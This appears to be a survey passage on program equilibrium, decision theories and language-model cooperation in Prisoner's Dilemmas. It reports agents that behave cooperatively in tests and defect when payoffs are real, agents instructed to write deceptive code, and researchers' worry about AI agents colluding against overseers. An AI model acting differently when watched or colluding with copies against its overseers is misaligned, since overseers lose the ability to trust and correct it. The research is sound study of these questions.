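Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. The new paper uses a proof system in which the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. So DUPOC can prove that CUPOD will cooperate if and only if CUPOD can prove that DUPOC will defect. If both proof searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches must therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues hadn't been able to rely on the swap because it isn't valid in every proof system.

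Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. AI agents wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines. They also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the program defects against everyone.

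Human designers can evidently misjudge what a two-line rule will do. That weakens the idea that they will settle into an equilibrium, since designers who can't predict how their programs will behave can't reliably choose best responses.

### Programs that exploit unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

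PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the program cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that there is no such proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that even one statement has no proof would show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

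With the usual payoffs, the row program gets:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against copy-checker | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-checker | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot behaves much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and raises the same moral question. Barasz and colleagues answer with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital but almost never does, so in a sense it cooperates with you, yet you have no obligation to infect your friends in return. The example works because most people don't care about a virus's interests, but an AI assistant that always cooperates may be acting for a person whose interests they do care about.

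Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than a program that always defects, and it sometimes does better. But no program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it alone and cooperates with all others.

### Programs that run each other

Proof search may be hopeless if the opponent is a large and messy program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that does not search for proofs. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as that program's opponent, and copies the resulting move.

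The small probability prevents the endless loop. When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first, and so on, but each run has a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain by cooperating immediately. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If both use the same $\varepsilon$, a chain has $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average.

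Cooperation is stable only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A program that always defects meets cooperation with probability $\varepsilon$, so it gets

$$5\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon.$$

This is no more than 3 if $\varepsilon \le 1/2$. But an opponent can also defect only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability $p$, both when it plays and when the other program runs it. It then meets cooperation with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$, and its expected payoff is

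$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3 - 5\varepsilon)\,p - (1-\varepsilon)\,p^2.$$

This equals 3 at $p = 1$, where its slope is $1 - 3\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3, the slope is negative, so the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, an opponent that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3, always cooperating is a best response.

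Oesterheld's program works much like Tit for Tat, but with simulated rounds instead of real ones and $1 - \varepsilon$ in place of the probability $\delta$ of another round. That is why $\varepsilon$ can be at most 1/3, just as $\delta$ must be at least 2/3 for Tit for Tat.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces defectors' payoffs but takes more computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an opponent that always defects gets 1.2, and the program gets 0.95, slightly less than it would get by defecting. Two cooperating programs then need a chain of 20 runs on average.

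*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either immediately or by copying FairBot's move. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate, and as before, Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. The simulating program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates its occasional cooperation with defectors. The copy-checker cooperates with none of these programs. This is good evidence that designers don't all have to adopt the same approach, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

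### More than two players

With three players, a program may need to run two opponents, each of which runs two more. Every run then starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ others on average. That is more than one if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, so the runs can multiply without end.

Running one randomly chosen opponent's program avoids this, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which it doesn't work. Players 2 and 3 can each either cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

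If player 2 defects, it gets 11. Punishment by player 1 alone reduces this to 8, which isn't enough to deter player 2. Its payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 also punishes it by defecting. But suppose player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be punishing player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The numbers determine how many earlier "rounds" to simulate, and each program simulates all the others in those rounds to detect who defected first. The chain still ends, because simulated programs always have fewer rounds left to simulate. With this shared randomness, simulation can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to.

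Without shared randomness, the improved programs still solve this game and sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original. But Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, no programs of this general kind can sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes they can sustain.

### Too many equilibria

Program games add cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither designer gains by submitting something else. In Hi-Lo, two programs that always pick Low are in equilibrium too.

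Designers can get out of joint defection by replacing programs that always defect with FairBot. A designer who switches still gets 1 against a defector, and she gets 3 if the other designer has also switched. But FairBot doesn't resolve disagreements about the terms of cooperation. Suppose agent 1's program always cooperates with a partner that cooperates at least half the time, and agent 2's program cooperates exactly half the time with a partner that accepts this and defects against all others. Agent 1 averages 1.5 and agent 2 averages 4. Agent 1's designer can't do better by switching programs, since any program that refuses these terms gets at most 1.

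She might have submitted a program that insists on 3 each. If agent 2's designer still demanded 4, the two programs would defect on each other and get 1 each, although both were willing to cooperate on some terms. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that natural extensions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without helping to solve them. Self-interested designers therefore still need a way to agree on an equilibrium, such as a convention, a prior negotiation or a shared habit of looking for the best joint outcome.

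### Code that is only partly visible

All these results assume that each program can read the code the other will actually run. A company might publish one program and run another, or show only how its agent behaves in tests.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that cooperation depends on what such evidence reveals. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then the equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs produce the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria without randomised moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players defect. For example, a company that can recognise when others are testing its agent can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects when the payoffs are real.

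To study partial transparency, they gave each program a probability for each possible opponent. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. They call the required probability the program's caution.

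In their experiments with eight programs, each level of caution had a sharp transparency threshold for cooperation. When caution was 0.8 and information was based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was joint defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which more successful programs spread reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the code. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency to cooperate.

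The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unresolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. If that question is resolved the other way, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but the change doesn't happen at a single threshold. The general finding is more secure than the numbers, because the theorem explains why cooperation needs some information about how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues, who worry about AI agents colluding against their overseers, see this as a reason to limit what some agents can learn about each other.

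### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Many current AI agents make decisions using neural networks, whose millions or billions of numerical parameters another agent can't usefully read. Proving anything about such a network may be impossible in practice. Another agent could simulate the network without understanding it, but would need a copy to run. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use language models to interpret one another's. A language model's interpretation is only approximate, so this approach lacks the certainty of a proof.

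Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can read such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Some models did much worse when they answered immediately. Mistral Small, for example, scored 40 per cent on the original code when it answered immediately and 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step. All the models did worse on programs that randomise.

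These models are at least a year old, and newer ones can probably do better. But a 12 per cent error rate matters a good deal if opponents can choose what code to submit. The test programs came from a public library and weren't written to mislead the reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two agents played ten of these games, and before each new game, each could see the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

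The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which were only moderately exploited. In a simulation where more successful types spread, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

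The agents made less use of program equilibrium than the setting allowed. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. The agents played ten games in a row, each with ten rounds, so they could respond to what their opponents had already done, and ordinary repeated play could account for most of the cooperation. A fairer test of Tennenholtz's idea would give the models a single one-round game, where reading the other program is the only way to make cooperation worthwhile.

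## Are the decisions of similar agents independent?

An agent that can't read its partner's code may still know that both run on the same language model. Even without exchanging messages or influencing each other, they will probably make the same move. Case analysis treats the partner's move as fixed, whereas superrational players expect it to match their own. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using imaginary predictors and perfect twins, but real twins now exist because companies deploy many copies of one model.

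### Three decision theories and a near copy

Suppose an assistant plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against another that runs on a slightly updated version of the same model. In earlier trials, the two made the same move nine times in ten, whether that move was to cooperate or to defect.

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what each of its moves would cause. Its move doesn't cause the other assistant's move, so it treats that move as fixed and defects, as in case analysis. In the best argument for this, a friend of the agent can see the other assistant's move in advance. Whichever move she saw, she would want the agent to defect, and the agent already knows this.

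A familiar objection to causal decision theory is that two agents who follow it get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. The main other objection is that such an agent would abandon the theory if it could. Before it was copied, it would choose to install a cooperative procedure in itself and its future copies, because that choice would cause both moves. A defender of the theory then has to say, as Parfit did about dispositions, that a procedure can be rational to adopt but irrational to follow.

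Under evidential decision theory, an agent makes the move that would be the best news to learn it had made. Let $a$ be the probability that the other assistant cooperates given that the agent does, and $d$ the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth $3a$ and defecting is worth $5d + (1-d)$, so the agent cooperates when

$$3a > 1 + 4d.$$

Here $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. A causal agent in effect sets $a = d$, so the condition never holds. The evidential theorist can point out that a causal agent ignores the correlation when it chooses, but after cooperating would rely on it to bet at long odds that its partner had cooperated too.

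Critics reply that an action isn't worth taking just because it's a sign of something good. In the standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a liking for smoking and cancer. Learning that you smoke would be bad news, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up, even though that wouldn't remove the gene. Its defenders answer that a smoker who notices his craving already has the bad news, so he learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette.

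In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If the other assistant computes the same function, it produces the same output, much as Hofstadter's schoolchildren all get 39. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the other assistant computing the same function, and expects it to defect otherwise. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.7, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1.

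This theory is attractive because it treats the near copy and the gene differently. The gene doesn't compute the agent's decision, so a functional agent smokes. The theory also does better than both rivals in a case of Parfit's, where a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she foresees that he will pay her once they reach town. In town, paying can't cause the rescue and gives no new evidence about it, so causal and evidential agents keep their money, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. A functional agent pays, because the driver's forecast depended on the same function as the agent's decision.

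But the theory needs an account of what else would be true if a fixed function had a different output, which resembles asking what would change if 507 divided by 13 were 49. There is no agreed account. The problem is worse for near copies, such as an updated model, because they don't compute quite the same function, and it is unclear how different two functions can be before an agent should stop treating them as one.

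### What two copies have in common

Even exact copies of a language model may make different moves, because language models usually sample their answers at random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability $p$ of cooperating, but they draw their moves separately. If $p$ is 0.7, both cooperate 49 per cent of the time and both defect 9 per cent of the time, so their moves match 58 per cent of the time.

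An evidential agent that knew $p$ would learn nothing about its copy from its own draw, so $a$ and $d$ would both equal $p$ and it should defect. The link gives it a reason to cooperate only while it is unsure of its own tendencies. Suppose it thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Then $a$ is 0.82 and $d$ is 0.18, and cooperating is worth 2.46 against 1.72 for defecting. This reason weakens as the agent comes to know itself better, just as the smoker with a craving learns nothing from smoking. A functional agent avoids this difficulty because it regards itself as choosing $p$ for both copies.

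In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves in this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats an agent's policy as separate from the world the agent predicts. Their "embedded" agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so what they learn about themselves can change what they expect others to do. Two agents may be similar because they come from the same base model, or because they separately reached the same solution to a task.

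The paper also gives a reason to expect similarity before seeing evidence of it. A world with two agents that run similar programs takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated programs. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore start out expecting some link between itself and the other agent. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, its predictions converge on the truth. Groups of such agents end up close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own choices correlate with the others'.

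This is a good argument that agents should make the predictions evidential decision theory requires. But a causal decision theorist can accept all of those predictions and still deny that a correlation is a reason to act.

### An equilibrium for partly similar agents

Near copies fall somewhere between independent agents and exact ones. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe this range with a number $b$, the probability that the other agent changes its strategy in the same way if this agent changes its own. In a symmetric two-player game, both players using strategy $s$ is a $b$-similarity equilibrium if

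$$u(s, s) \ge u\big(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big) \quad \text{for every alternative } s'.$$

If $b = 0$, the other player's strategy doesn't change, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. If $b = 1$, the players use whichever common strategy is best for them, as in Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium.

Suppose first that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that agents consider only switching outright from one move to the other. If an agent abandons joint cooperation, it gets 1 if its partner follows, which happens with probability $b$, and 5 if not. Its average payoff is $5 - 4b$, so cooperation is stable when $b$ is at least 1/2. An agent that abandons joint defection gets $3b$ on average, so defection is stable when $b$ is at most 1/3. The same thresholds apply to an agent that is unsure whether a stranger shares its procedure.

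The full definition also allows agents to change their probabilities, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. At $b = 1/2$, an agent that defects half the time can expect 3.125, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Even if its partner makes the same change, the two draw their moves separately, so the agent will sometimes defect while its partner cooperates.

If both agents cooperate and one raises its probability of defecting by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it gains $2\varepsilon$ from its own change and loses $3b\varepsilon$ from its partner's, so cooperation is stable only when $b$ is at least 2/3. If both defect and one starts cooperating with probability $\varepsilon$, it loses $\varepsilon$ from its own change and gains $4b\varepsilon$ from its partner's, so defection is stable only when $b$ is at most 1/4. When $b$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, both agents cooperate with probability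 $(4b-1)/(1+b)$.

All of these numbers also appeared for an agent that gives weight $w$ to its partner's payoff. In a symmetric game, each player loses the same amount when the other defects, so a selfish agent with similarity $b$ makes the same calculation as a caring agent with $w = b$, and observers who see only their moves can't tell them apart.

People often read "90 per cent similar" more simply, as the chance $s$ that two agents make the same move. Then $a = s$ and $d = 1 - s$, and cooperating is better when $3s > 5 - 4s$.

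| What similarity measures | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the other switches too, outright switches only | $b \ge 1/2$ | $b \le 1/3$ |
| Chance that the other switches too, any change of probabilities | $b \ge 2/3$ | $b \le 1/4$ |
| Chance that the moves match | $s > 5/7$ | $s < 5/7$ |

A score of 70 per cent therefore supports cooperation if it measures $b$ and defection if it measures $s$. The two measures can differ by much more than that. If two agents each decide by tossing a coin, they match half the time, but $b$ is zero. Two programs that always defect match every time, and their record doesn't show what either would do if the other had reason to cooperate. A company therefore can't measure $b$ just by counting how often its agents agree.

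Kundu and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, an equilibrium of this kind falls short of the best common strategy by at most $1 - b$ times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. With $b = 0.9$ and our payoffs, each agent gets at least 2.5. The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups, because $b$ is raised to the power of the number of other players. With ten players, it allows a shortfall of 61 per cent of the gap.

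Some games have no such equilibrium for certain values of $b$. In one example, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns 2 more than that price, and the other earns 2 less than it. If both charge 2 and $b$ is above 2/5, a seller gains by switching to 5 in the hope that the other will follow. If both charge the same price above 2 and $b$ is below 1/2, a seller gains by undercutting the other by 1. When $b$ is between 2/5 and 1/2, no pair of equal prices is stable, and randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

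The concept is meant to describe how language models decide. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees only a correlation won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of $b$.

### Telling language models how similar they are

To test the description, the researchers gave nine language models a similarity score and observed their choices in five games, with ten samples for each decision. The scores were percentages that the researchers made up at this stage. They told the models that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason when they face the same problem, that each agent was trying to maximise its own points, and that both could see the score.

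Their Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In this version, an agent always gains 1 by defecting, so cooperation replaces defection at $b = 1/2$ whether or not agents can randomise. The matching rule requires a score above 75 per cent.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had found the same for recent models in dilemmas played once, with or without reasoning enabled. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

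- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, then fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o randomised throughout and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

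Ten samples leave a lot of uncertainty about a rate like 70 per cent, but not about a change from never cooperating to always cooperating.

Claude's written reasoning may explain its odd pattern. In one answer at 80 per cent, it used the matching rule and calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. In one answer at 100 per cent, it argued that two agents who reason identically would both see that defecting dominates, and so both would defect. Hofstadter's opponents can make the same argument about rational players, and GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way.

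Several results suggest that the six responsive models, or at least those the researchers tested further, calculate with the score. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. Adding 3 or 7 points to a player's payoff when its partner cooperates lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10. With this change, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at around 50 per cent.

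Other results fit less well. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent and Claude never did. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, the threshold is still 1/2, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed and wasn't available.

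The researchers told models that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, personality or expert knowledge. In two control conditions, it came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so it could carry no information about either agent. The most worrying result is that Gemini and Claude still cooperated when these random scores were high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. An opponent that could attach a high score to itself could exploit models like these.

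The researchers also computed similarity scores from the models' real answers and had the models play each other. Scores based on personality questions or moral dilemmas led to average payoffs of about 1.7, where joint defection gives each player 1 and joint cooperation gives each 2. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, led to an average of 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations on the same exam and rated their similarity themselves, the average was 1.62. Cooperation therefore depended heavily on the choice of test, though agreement on any of these tests is at best indirect evidence of what a partner will do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

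Another language model sorted the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The answers suggest that these models cooperated because they expected to gain by it. But the prompt told them to maximise their own points, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice.

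### Which theories models favour

Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly. In 2025, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some test whether a model can work out what follows from a given theory, and others ask what it would do, for example in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. More capable models tended to give answers more in line with evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

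This trend is weaker support for evidential decision theory than it may appear. It could equally be a trend towards functional decision theory, which gives the same answer to nearly all of the questions. A model's answer to a puzzle also doesn't show how it will act when its principal's money is at stake.

Training can also have the opposite effect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes the effect of reinforcement learning in a game where a model decides whether to give up one point so that its copy gets two. A likely explanation is that training rewards each sampled move separately. Defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does, so training favours defection even though both copies would score higher if they both cooperated. If so, training an agent against copies of itself may teach it causal decision theory without its developers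 intending to.

Models may cooperate with copies of themselves because the copies reason alike or because models favour their own kind. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Cooperation depended on the expected link between the choices, as both evidential and functional decision theory prescribe, and shared identity added nothing. The models still differed widely, and some reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which used 38 games, likewise found that cooperation varies between providers and model generations.

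In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) go further and let agents infer similarity for themselves. Their agents consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally, a result the researchers explain with the theory of embedded agents. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either the full history of their own interactions or how each had played against the same third parties. The second arrangement is more informative, because agents that have already played each other may just be returning past cooperation.

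### A test of the link

The experiments with invented scores show how models respond to a claim about similarity, but they don't measure how strongly the choices of actual near copies are linked, which an agent needs to know.

Researchers could measure this by giving a model and its near copy thousands of differently worded one-round dilemmas, with no score and no history, and recording both moves. The copy's cooperation rate is $a$ when the model cooperates and $d$ when the model defects. Some of the difference will come from the wording, which the model has read before it chooses. To allow for this, they could first ask the model how likely it is to cooperate, and compare $a$ and $d$ only among dilemmas where it gave the same forecast. If $3a$ is still greater than $1 + 4d$, the model's choice gives it new information about its copy, and the link is strong enough for an evidential agent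 to cooperate.

The same model should then be paired with unrelated partners that carry a high but random score. If it cooperated with the near copies but defected against the unrelated partners, that would show that it responds to the link itself rather than to the score. A causal decision theorist could accept all these results and would still defect.

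## Does concern for others belong in the preferences or in the procedure?

An altruist can be impossible to distinguish from a selfish agent that expects its partner to follow its lead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they have the same thresholds for cooperating and defecting if the weight $w$ that the altruist puts on its partner's payoff equals the chance $b$ that the selfish agent's partner makes the same change. The altruist's concern for others is in its preferences, while the selfish agent's procedure leads it to act as if it had that concern.

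### Why the thresholds are the same

Suppose both agents in a symmetric game cooperate with the same probability, and one of them considers raising its probability by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Let $A$ be the rate at which this changes its own payoff and $B$ the rate at which it changes its partner's. An altruist counts both effects, so its objective changes by

$$(A + wB)\,\varepsilon.$$

A similarity reasoner ignores the partner's payoff but expects the partner to make the same change with probability $b$. Because the game is symmetric, the partner's change affects the agent exactly as the agent's change affects the partner, at the rate $B$. The similarity reasoner's expected payoff therefore changes by

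$$(A + bB)\,\varepsilon.$$

If $w = b$, the two agents always agree on whether a small change is worth making. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $A$ is −2 and $B$ is 3 when both cooperate, and they are −1 and 4 when both defect, so the sums change sign at 2/3 and 1/4 respectively. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives the same condition for any number of players.

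An altruist and a similarity reasoner that agree about small changes can disagree about large ones. An altruist takes its partner's move as fixed, so a change twice as large is worth twice as much to it. A similarity reasoner also considers what happens when both agents change. Suppose two agents in Hi-Lo both pick Low. If one of them occasionally picks High, they fail to match and both lose, so neither kind of agent would make a small change. But a similarity reasoner that switches to High altogether expects $2b$, which is more than the 1 it gets from Low if $b$ is above 1/2. An altruist expects only a mismatch from switching, so it stays with Low however much weight it gives its partner's payoff.

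### A preference that imitates a procedure

Alger and Weibull also describe an agent they call a moralist, which maximises

$$(1-\kappa)\,u(x, y) + \kappa\,u(x, x),$$

where $x$ is its own strategy and $y$ its partner's. The first term is the payoff it will actually get. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does, so $\kappa$ measures how seriously the agent takes the question Binmore's mother asked.

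Since expected payoffs are averages, the sum equals the payoff against a partner that switches to $x$ with probability $\kappa$. Kundu and colleagues use the same formula in their similarity equilibrium, with $b$ in place of $\kappa$. They meant $b$ as a belief about the partner, whereas $\kappa$ is part of the moralist's preferences.

One could therefore follow Binmore and put even this procedure into the payoffs, but the resulting preferences would no longer be only about outcomes. A moralist with $\kappa = 0.8$ picks High in Hi-Lo even if it knows that its partner will pick Low. It then gets 0 instead of 1, but this isn't a mistake by its own standards, because it values High for what would happen if both picked it. A similarity reasoner that knew its partner would pick Low would pick Low too. If it began with a high $b$ and its partner kept choosing differently, it would lower $b$, but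 the same experience would give the moralist no reason to change $\kappa$.

*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that moralist preferences have much the same effect as a false belief that one's action affects the opponent's, which psychologists call magical thinking. That is a good reason to use the preference version for people, since it doesn't require them to believe anything false. But when two copies of one program interact, each may be correct to expect the other to do the same.

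Moralists can also change what a whole population does. Suppose many agents play Hi-Lo and all pick Low. Selfish and altruistic agents will switch to High only once a third of the others have. By Alger and Weibull's formula, a moralist with $\kappa = 1/4$ will switch once 22 per cent of the others have, and one with $\kappa$ above 1/2 will switch even if no one else has. A few strong moralists can thus start a cascade that selfish agents eventually join, though the first to switch lose by doing so.

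Concern for others can also enter the procedure more literally. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) distinguishes altruism in preferences from altruism in strategy. In a Berge equilibrium, for example, the other players' moves maximise each player's payoff, given that player's own move. Joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Berge equilibrium. The paper cites a 2023 result that in symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are almost always also Kantian equilibria, even though Kantian players each maximise their own payoff.

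An observer who sees two agents cooperate can therefore explain it in many ways. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) automates the search for such explanations. Its program takes an outcome, generates ways each player might see the game, and keeps those in which the observed moves form an equilibrium. One of its test cases is joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cases that separate the motives

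The explanations make different predictions in other situations. The table compares an altruist with $w = 0.8$, a similarity reasoner that assigns $b = 0.8$ to similar partners, a constrained maximizer, and a reputation-seeker, which cooperates only to get better treatment later. All the cases except Hi-Lo are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

| | Altruist | Similarity reasoner | Constrained maximizer | Reputation-seeker |
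| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A partner known to defect | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects, unless this would look bad |
| A copy with opposed goals | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates if it expects the copy to | Cooperates only if others will find out |
| Hi-Lo, after both have always picked Low | Low | High | Low, unless it expects a joint switch | Low |
| A choice nobody will see, after the partner has cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

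Against a known defector, the similarity reasoner has no reason to cooperate, because it no longer expects the partner to follow.

In the second case, the copy might work for a rival company. The similarity reasoner doesn't care what the copy wants as long as the copy decides in the same way. But if whatever one gains the other loses, there is nothing to gain by cooperating, and even an altruist would help only if its $w$ were above 1. An agent may also have a motive that isn't in the table. It may help its copies because they will use the help to pursue the agent's own goals, in which case it would stop if their goals diverged.

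The constrained maximizer and the similarity reasoner act differently in the last case. Once the partner has moved, a similarity reasoner who follows evidential decision theory defects. One who follows functional decision theory might still cooperate if the partner had predicted this choice, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

A further test is to change what is at stake for the partner. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, points out that altruists, unlike moralists, respond to information about the other's welfare. If an altruist with $w = 0.8$ learns that the game's payoffs matter only a tenth as much to its partner as it had thought, it acts as if $w$ were 0.08 and defects. A similarity reasoner's calculation stays the same because it includes only the reasoner's own payoffs. Alger cites experiments that distinguish altruistic from moral motives in people.

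Altruism can even make cooperation harder in repeated play. Alger and Weibull show that a little altruism helps. With $w = 0.2$, the chance of another round needed for Grim to work falls from 1/2 to about 0.37. But when $w$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, Grim fails however long the game is likely to last. An agent with $w = 1/2$ that faces a defector would rather cooperate than defect, since it values the outcomes at 2.5 and 1.5 respectively. Its threat to defect forever is therefore not credible, but it still doesn't care enough about its partner to cooperate unless it faces such a threat itself.

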